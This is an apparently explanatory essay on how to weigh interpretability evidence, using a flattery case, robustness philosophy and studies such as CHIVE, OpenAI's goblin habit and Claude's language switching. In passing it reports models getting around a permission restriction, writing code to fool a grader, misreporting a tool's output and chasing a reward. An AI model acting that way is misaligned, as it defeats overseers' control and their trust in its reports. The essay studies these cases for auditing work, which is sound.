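In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jittering in water. He suspected that the cause was peculiar to that species, so he tried other pollens, which also jittered. To find out whether the particles had to come from living things, he tried powdered minerals and saw the same motion. These experiments were nearly identical, and a fault in how Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled all of them. Yet the physicist Jean Perrin later cited them as evidence that invisible movements within the liquid cause the motion, because each one eliminated a rival explanation. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support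 if the favored explanation predicts its result and a surviving rival predicts a different one.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a magnetized iron filing and an ordinary one, which look alike, weigh the same and feel the same when picked up. Looking, weighing and touching are quite different methods, but only a magnet can tell the filings apart. The researcher studying the praise likewise needs a method that gives different results for flattery and for deserved warm praise. A third tool that can't tell them apart is of little use, however unusual its design.

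Schupbach's account helps in choosing which method to add, but it doesn't by itself give the combined strength of results that agree. The equations for conditional independence do. Stegenga and Menon defend conditional independence as sufficient for gaining some support, though they agree with Schupbach that the gain is usually smaller than people assume. The two views are easy to combine, because a fault shared by several methods is itself a rival explanation of their agreement, and none of those methods can rule it out. The dispute continues, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the methods are theoretical models.

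### What interpretability methods have in common

The table below applies these ideas to six methods. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Prompt edits test whether changing part of the input changes the output, and training-data inspection is a search for examples that could have taught the model the behavior.

| Method | What it assumes | How it can fail | A fault it can share |
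|---|---|---|---|
| **SAE latents** | The dictionary has a latent for the cause, with the right label | The nearest latent stands in for a missing one | With probes: the cause is not a single direction |
| **Probes** | The training examples differ only in the chosen property | The probe detects a correlate, such as superlatives | With verbalizers: training examples in which flattery and warm praise go together |
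| **Activation verbalizers** | The description reflects the activations | The verbalizer produces a plausible guess about the conversation | With SAE labels: a language model's mistaken idea of flattery |
| **Attribution** | Small changes predict the effect of large ones | The model's response is far from a straight line | With SAE latents: a missing latent gets no score |
| **Prompt edits** | The edit changes only the suspected feature | Deleting a remark also changes the prompt's length or tone | With training-data inspection: the investigator tests only the cause they suspect |
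| **Training-data inspection** | A reader can recognize the examples that mattered | Examples look relevant but had no effect | With SAE labels: a wrong label guides the search |

An SAE and an attribution score for its latents are a weak pair because both depend on the same dictionary. An SAE and a set of prompt edits are more independent, since editing a prompt requires no dictionary or activations. But the researcher can lose that independence by using the same language model to label the latents and to grade the replies to the edited prompts for flattery.

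A tool can also lose its independence from another while researchers are developing it. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, repeats a warning from the philosopher William Bechtel that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones. If the researcher adjusts the probe until it matches the SAE on a few familiar conversations, its later agreement with the SAE will partly reflect those adjustments.

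Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends comparing several ways of finding a circuit, including activation patching, attribution, weight analysis and probes. It borrows the idea from a 2016 map of the human brain, whose makers drew boundaries between 180 areas where architecture, function, connectivity and topography agreed. The comparison is useful, but the methods should not all count equally as separate evidence. A common form of attribution estimates the effect of patching, so agreement between the two mainly shows that the estimate is accurate. Weight analysis is more independent because it requires no prompts.

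The methods in the table also address different levels of cause, so the researcher needs a hypothesis that makes a prediction at each level to combine them. For example, the model might praise the story because training taught it to reward a user's effort. If so, deleting the mention of two years of work should reduce the praise and weaken an internal state that tracks effort, and the training data should contain replies that earned high marks for praising effort. "Flattery" is too broad an explanation to be useful here, because almost any result at any level would seem to fit it.

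### When methods disagree

Stegenga thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to cases where methods agree, because methods usually don't agree. Clinicians who treated influenza patients concluded that the virus spreads by close contact, because outbreaks rarely reached people far away. Other scientists used mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aircraft to argue that it can spread through the air. Using more methods did not settle the question, and there was no agreed way to weigh the results. In the simplest case, where two independent methods are equally reliable and only one supports the flattery latent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1 and the researcher's confidence in that latent returns to 20 percent.

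Stegenga distinguishes inconsistency, where one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, from incongruity, where the results are about different things and can be compared only with further assumptions. Incongruity is easy to mistake for inconsistency. If a probe detects flattery but ablating the probe's direction doesn't change the model's behavior, both results can be correct.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much a conclusion can vary with the analyst's choices. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. Mahale tested GPT-2 on the familiar task of naming the person who receives an object. Each circuit was a subset of the 32,491 connections between the model's components. Mahale varied seven choices, such as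 how to ablate a component and how to score a circuit, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then described each circuit by whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and by how widely it was spread.

The descriptions differed in 73.2 percent of pairs. The most common description, a widely distributed circuit in early layers, accounted for 41 percent of the results, and the second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, accounted for 28 percent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections.

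The 73 percent figure includes pairs that differ only in how widely the circuit is spread, so it overstates the rate of outright contradiction. The layers differed in 57 percent of pairs, and judging from the overall shares, about 42 percent of pairs had one circuit in early layers and the other in late ones. The circuits also ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the disagreement fell to 27 percent, compared with 38 percent for random circuits of the same sizes, so the tool did find some real structure. But the size depended on the other choices, and a second analyst would not know which size to use. The 27 percent figure therefore understates the disagreement that analysts would face in practice.

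Some of the combinations measured different things. Comprehensiveness scores a circuit by what the model loses when the circuit is removed, while sufficiency scores it by what the circuit can do alone. If a backup can take over from the main component, the two scores can favor different circuits without either being wrong. The choice of score affected the conclusions more than any of the other six choices. How a component is ablated also changes what is being measured. In an example from Mechanistic Validity, replacing one attention head's output with zeros lowers GPT-2's preference for the right name by about 2.1 points. The drop is 1.2 points when the replacement is the head's average output, and 0.8 when it is the head's output on a different prompt.

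But different questions can't explain all of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits scored in the same way, the descriptions still differed in 59 percent of pairs. Nor were the circuits equivalent versions of one mechanism, since two circuits were right on the same sentences hardly more often than chance would predict from their overall accuracy.

Mahale used one tool on one model and one task, so the study compares settings rather than independent methods. The analyses placed the same behavior at opposite ends of the model. A fault they shared can't explain that difference, so at least some of the conclusions must depend on the analyst's settings. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, because a shared fault might have produced it. The researcher with the flattery latent can run the same check with little effort by varying the layer, the dictionary size and the ablation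 method before trying a second tool. If the latent remains the leading candidate only under the original settings, a probe that also identifies it would confirm a result that the SAE does not reliably produce.

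## Checking a cause through prompts and training records

Some checks need no access to the model's activations. The researcher can delete the remark about two years of work, generate new replies and count how many still call the story masterful. A developer can also search the training data for whatever might have taught the model to flatter. A gap in the SAE's dictionary can't distort either result. But a person or a language model still decides what to edit, where to search and how to read the replies, and any of these decisions can make the check circular again.

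### Measuring the effect of a prompt edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated experiments of this kind. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), was developed at Anthropic and looks for odd behavior in ordinary conversations. It generates 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags anything unexpected in them. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on the behavior, each time editing the prompt, generating 30 new responses and measuring how much the rate of the behavior has changed.

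Google's model Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. The function picks a random whole number from zero up to but not including `max`, then adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57 percent. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled out that code as the cause. Gemma apparently based its answer on the meaning of the names instead of the arithmetic.

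Karvonen and colleagues use the measured outcomes as reference answers rather than the explanations the agent also writes for each behavior, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behavior if the behavior's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between. The labels therefore don't depend on any interpretability tool or on whether the agent's explanations are right.

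A language model picked the most informative experiments after seeing their results, so luck could have inflated some of the effects, though this is unlikely to matter much. The difference between two rates measured on 30 responses each has a standard error of at most about 13 percentage points, so a change of 50 points is nearly four standard errors. The team also repeated the edits and kept only the roughly 90 percent that gave the same result.

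The language model that scores the responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a more serious weakness. It answers one yes-or-no question about every response. Another model sets that question before the experiments start, so the agent can't redefine the behavior halfway through. Anyone can check Sonnet's answers about Gemma's error with arithmetic, but answers about flattery can't be checked that way, so Sonnet could make the same mistake in every experiment.

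The agent also tests only the causes it proposes, and an edit may change more than it intended. Another model checks for edits that alter several things at once, and the team discarded about a tenth of the remaining cases for that reason. Even an edit that changes only one thing identifies only a cause in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations do not cover the model's internal computation or its training. The names `max` and `min` mislead Gemma, but many internal mechanisms could produce that result.

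### Why reading activations did not help

The team used these outcomes to test three interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some versions of the test, it was also allowed up to five calls to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Another was an SAE, which returned the 15 most active latents at each chosen token, with their labels.

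The remaining tool, a natural-language autoencoder, resembles an SAE with sentences in place of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they built it from two language models. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training makes the following error small on average:

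$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

As with an SAE, this objective does not require the description to be true. The descriptions usually get the theme right but often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Before the main training, the team taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when told to imagine what a model reading the text would be thinking about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

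The table shows how well the predictors did on 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 1 would mean they always gave a higher probability to edits that mattered than to edits that didn't, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
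| **GPT-5.5** | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions noticeably worse. The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are important because Claude models ran the investigations and might have chosen edits that suited another Claude model. The team also varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call, and the largest gain it saw was 0.004. The results were similar with a second model, Qwen3-8B.

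The tools changed some of the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of the edits that mattered and 10 percent of those that didn't, mostly toward predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the others, so the changes roughly canceled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their output rarely connects a cause to its effect. They examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behavior, and found an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behavior in only three cases (0.6 percent). Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of the edits that changed the behavior, but also for 30 percent of those that didn't. The descriptions mostly repeated what a reader could already see in the conversation, and adding the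 hints to a prediction from the conversation alone improved the score by 0.001.

The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes made a wrong explanation look better. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had identified where the name came from and leaned toward the right answer.

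The flattery label could mislead the researcher in the same way. The researcher can compare their own predictions about the effects of prompt edits with those of a colleague who reads only the conversation. If the colleague's predictions are just as accurate, the SAE has not yet added anything to the explanation.

All three tools had helped researchers find planted behaviors, but that success may not carry over to unplanned ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves traces that don't fit the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active although nothing in the prompt mentions it. The cause of an unplanned behavior is often an ordinary feature of the prompt, which would be present in the activations whether or not it caused the behavior.

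The result applies only to reading activations. The team did not allow steering or ablation, because changing the model comes close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict. The result therefore does not affect the evidence from ablating the flattery latent.

A model may also contain useful information that these tools don't extract. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a November study that used CHIVE's method for part of its training data, added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the model's own behavior. On tests such as detecting sycophancy, the observer averaged 0.907 on the same scale, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the conversation and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the study takes as evidence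 that sharing the model's weights helps. But both also scored well below the untrained outside model, so the training may have suited them badly. The tests also measure how well misbehavior is detected, which is easier than explaining its cause.

### When the same pipeline writes the explanations and the test

CHIVE also shows how a partly circular score can overstate a method's success. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, using the agent's explanations as examples. They selected investigations with a single clear trigger and scored the trained models on whether they mentioned that trigger. Every trained model improved, but the team calls this evaluation "somewhat circular" because the same pipeline generated both the training examples and the answers used for scoring.

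In a different test, other language models read the explanations and predicted the measured effects of prompt edits. The explanations helped the weaker readers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described effects that often did not occur. The trained models had learned to write explanations like the agent's, which was enough to improve the first score, but an explanation had to be right about what the model would do to help a strong reader.

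### What the result means for system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, often for questions that can't be answered by editing a prompt. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to apply their result directly to that work. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. Investigators may also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific. Many claims in system cards are also about what a model believed, such as that it knew its code was concealing misbehavior.

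These claims often imply causation, though. The post describes a model that got around a restriction on its permissions and, according to the tools, regarded this as legitimate. That is reassuring only if readers assume the model would have respected the restriction had it thought getting around it was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such output as only "suggestive evidence" until an experiment tests them. They add that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the conversation, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

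This is a fair reading of the evidence. The differences they list could make the tools more useful in system cards than in CHIVE, but nobody has shown that they do, and it is hard to trust a tool on complicated behaviors when it fails on simple ones.

### OpenAI's goblins

Developers need training records to find out where a model's habit came from, because prompt edits can't explain its origin. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much developers can learn from those records without reading activations. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent.

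The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as common with the setting as without it. Counting a word requires no SAE and no judgment about style, so the concentration is certain. Its meaning is less so, because people who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more often about fantasy games.

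OpenAI's next comparison avoids that difficulty. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores. Codex compared outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. This reward had been part of training long before anyone suspected it, so the suspicion cannot have influenced its scores.

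However, the reward may favor playful language in general. If it also scored words like "wizard" and "pirate" higher, creature words would be just one kind of playful language the model could have picked up. OpenAI reports no comparison with other playful words. A reward can also strengthen only what a model already produces, so it doesn't explain why the model first mentioned goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The company concludes that the habit spread beyond that personality, and suggests a loop in which some of the model's own outputs containing goblins became examples for later training. It found many such examples in GPT-5.5's training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4, so the prompt alone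 can't explain the habit.

OpenAI then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired, which confirms that the prompt mattered but is little evidence about the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex prompt to avoid the creatures. If a later model doesn't mention goblins, the reason could be the missing reward or the filter, which would remove the words regardless of what had caused them. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with only one of the changes. The evidence makes the reward a very likely cause of the increase, but it doesn't show how much of the habit would have appeared without the reward.

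### Claude's language switching

In the next case, an interpretability tool provided the lead. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. For example, the model replied in Russian to an English message from a distressed user who was drinking vodka at three in the morning. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that an activation oracle, using activations from before the word "vodka", had described the message as probably translated from Russian. An SAE latent for Russia also became active before that word.

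The system card does not identify what in training caused the behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated further with their natural-language autoencoder. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the language of the coming reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, the model still answered in Russian, so the most obvious cue was not necessary.

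The tool's descriptions made it seem as if the model was looking for the user's "real" language. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

The autoencoder played no part in creating those examples, and the search could have found none, so it was a real test of the idea. The examples could also teach the behavior, since a model trained on them learns to answer English text in Russian. The malformed pairs are therefore probably at least part of the cause.

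The weakness is that the team looked for the fault the tool had led them to expect. Training sets are so large that a search for a particular kind of error may find examples whether or not they affected the model. The team could have made the search more informative by counting the pairs and checking whether their languages matched those the model switched to. They could also have searched just as hard for a fault that should cause some other behavior, to see how easily such faults turn up. The paper doesn't report any of these checks or the results of retraining a model without the pairs.

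Agreement between the tools is weaker evidence than it seems. The "activation oracle" in the system card wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions, and the later paper presents what looks like the same analysis of the same five conversations under the tool's new name. Treating the two as separate methods would probably count one method twice. The SAE is a different tool, but its latent shows only that the model represented Russia, not that this representation caused the reply.

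Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test that by editing one of the autoencoder's descriptions, having the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steering the model with the difference. In another experiment, Claude had read in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. For language switching, they could have changed "Russian" to "English", but they report no such test, so the internal cause remains unresolved.

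It is also unclear whether anyone needed the tool to think of the training fault. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. Opus 4.1 listed malformed data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten and had it among its first three guesses in six. The researchers already knew the answer when they wrote the description, and their choice of details may have given it away. This question affects only how useful the autoencoder was, because the malformed pairs are equally good evidence whoever thought of looking for them.

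In another case from the same audit, one analysis of activations corrected another. Claude had to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The testers had rigged the program to return 492, but Claude reported 491 as if the program had returned it. Latents related to deception were active, which suggested that Claude meant to mislead the user. Anthropic then traced how latents influenced one another and the answer, and found that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that. The deception latents became active only after Claude had given the answer, so they could not have caused it.

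This second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the order of events, but it comes from tools that read the same model's activations and partly share a method. Editing the prompt could test the explanation independently. If Claude relies on its own calculation, it should repeat the program's wrong answer when the problem is too hard for it to solve without the program.

### AuditBench's accidental user turns

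The strongest of these cases began as a mistake in a benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the AuditBench models for behaviors they had not planted. A language model scanned 11,060 transcripts and found one behavior that the researchers could reproduce. After finishing their reply, some models went on to write the user's next message. This happened in 2,240 transcripts (20.3 percent), all but five of which came from models trained with KTO, the method that also penalizes answers revealing the planted behavior.

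This pattern led the team to the KTO data. In an average of 11.2 percent of the training pairs, the model was supposed to imitate a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained all the affected models and repeated the benchmark's experiments.

To measure the effect, they generated 200 responses to each of 20 prompts from the worst-affected model. Before the correction, 66.3 percent of the responses contained an invented user message. Afterwards a classifier flagged 0.6 percent, and the team read these and found only false alarms. The team had chosen this model and half of the prompts because they had shown the fault, so luck alone would probably have produced some improvement, but it can't plausibly explain a fall from 66 percent to zero.

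This evidence avoids most of the problems in the other two cases. A language model found the behavior, but anyone can see whether a reply contains a message from the user, and reading the flagged responses exposed the classifier's mistakes. The team changed the suspected data and retrained, whereas OpenAI made several changes at once and Anthropic reported no retraining. No interpretability tool had proposed the cause, so confirming it could not make such a tool look more reliable.

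The team made the before-and-after measurement on only one model, although it corrected all the KTO data in the same way. It looked for other side effects in three of the retrained models and acknowledges that it could have missed subtler ones. It fixed the fault without examining which internal state made the models continue past the end of their turn.

The faulty models could be useful for testing interpretability tools. Calibrating a tool on unplanned behaviors requires cases like this one, where the training cause is known without using an SAE. Researchers could apply a tool to the uncorrected models and see whether it leads them to the user messages in the data. This would be an easy test because the faulty pairs taught the behavior so directly, whereas flattery probably comes from thousands of ratings that each looked reasonable.

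### Tracing the praise for the short story

The researcher can now plan a test of the flattery explanation and write down what each result would mean before collecting data. At least three explanations are plausible. The model may be flattering the user, rewarding effort no matter whose it was, or unable to tell that the story is bad.

The researcher writes three new versions of the prompt, each with several wordings, and generates 30 replies to each version. People who don't know which version produced a reply judge whether it recommends sending the story to publishers without revision, which avoids arguments about what counts as flattery. As in CHIVE, a fall of at least 50 points counts as a drop, and a change of at most 15 counts as no change. For anything in between, the researcher generates more replies.

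| Change to the prompt | If the model flatters the user | If it rewards effort | If it misjudges the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the two years of work with an equally long remark about the weather | Praise continues | Praise drops | Praise continues |
| Present the story as a stranger's two years of work | Praise drops | Praise continues | Praise continues |
| Make both changes | Praise drops | Praise drops | Praise continues |

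The replacement remark ensures that a drop in praise isn't due to a shorter prompt. If either change alone ends the praise, the model praises the story only when both conditions are present, which means it flatters users who mention their effort. If the praise drops only when the researcher makes both changes, either condition is enough to produce it. If the praise never drops, the researcher should ask the model to compare the muddled story with an excellent one. The model has probably misjudged the muddled story if it can't tell which is better; otherwise, it must have some other reason for the praise.

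These results would establish a cause in the prompt. To test whether the latent is the internal cause, the researcher measures its activity on the last token before the reply begins. Measuring it during the reply would also be circular, because a latent that responds to words like "masterful" will be inactive whenever the praise stops, even if it had no influence on the praise. If the latent is equally active before replies with and without praise, it doesn't explain the difference between them. If its activity before the reply varies with the praise, the researcher ablates it on the original prompt. Continued praise would be evidence that the latent isn't the cause, unless another component has taken over its role.

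Suppose instead that the ablation works, but the latent is active whenever the prompt mentions two years of work, even if the work is a stranger's. The researcher would then have found an internal cause, but would have to replace the label "flattery" with one about effort.

Next, a colleague who hasn't seen the label or the earlier results takes a random sample of training records in which the reward compared a warm reply with a critical reply to the same weak piece of writing. Random sampling keeps the colleague from picking only examples that fit the researcher's explanation. If the reward favored the warm reply in 75 percent of cases where the user mentioned effort and in 50 percent of the others, it could have taught the model to respond to effort. If the figure is 75 percent in both groups, the reward encourages praise in general and doesn't explain why mentioning effort matters. If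 it is 50 percent in both, the cause probably lies elsewhere in training.

Finally, the developers retrain the model twice from the same starting point, once without the suspect comparisons and once without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. They can use a smaller model if a full run costs too much, though the result may not hold for the original model. If the undeserved praise disappears only from the first retrained model, the comparisons are a training cause. If it remains in both, the model can learn the habit without them, perhaps from other data. If it disappears from both, something else about the retraining removed it, and the developers still don't know what taught the original model to praise the story.
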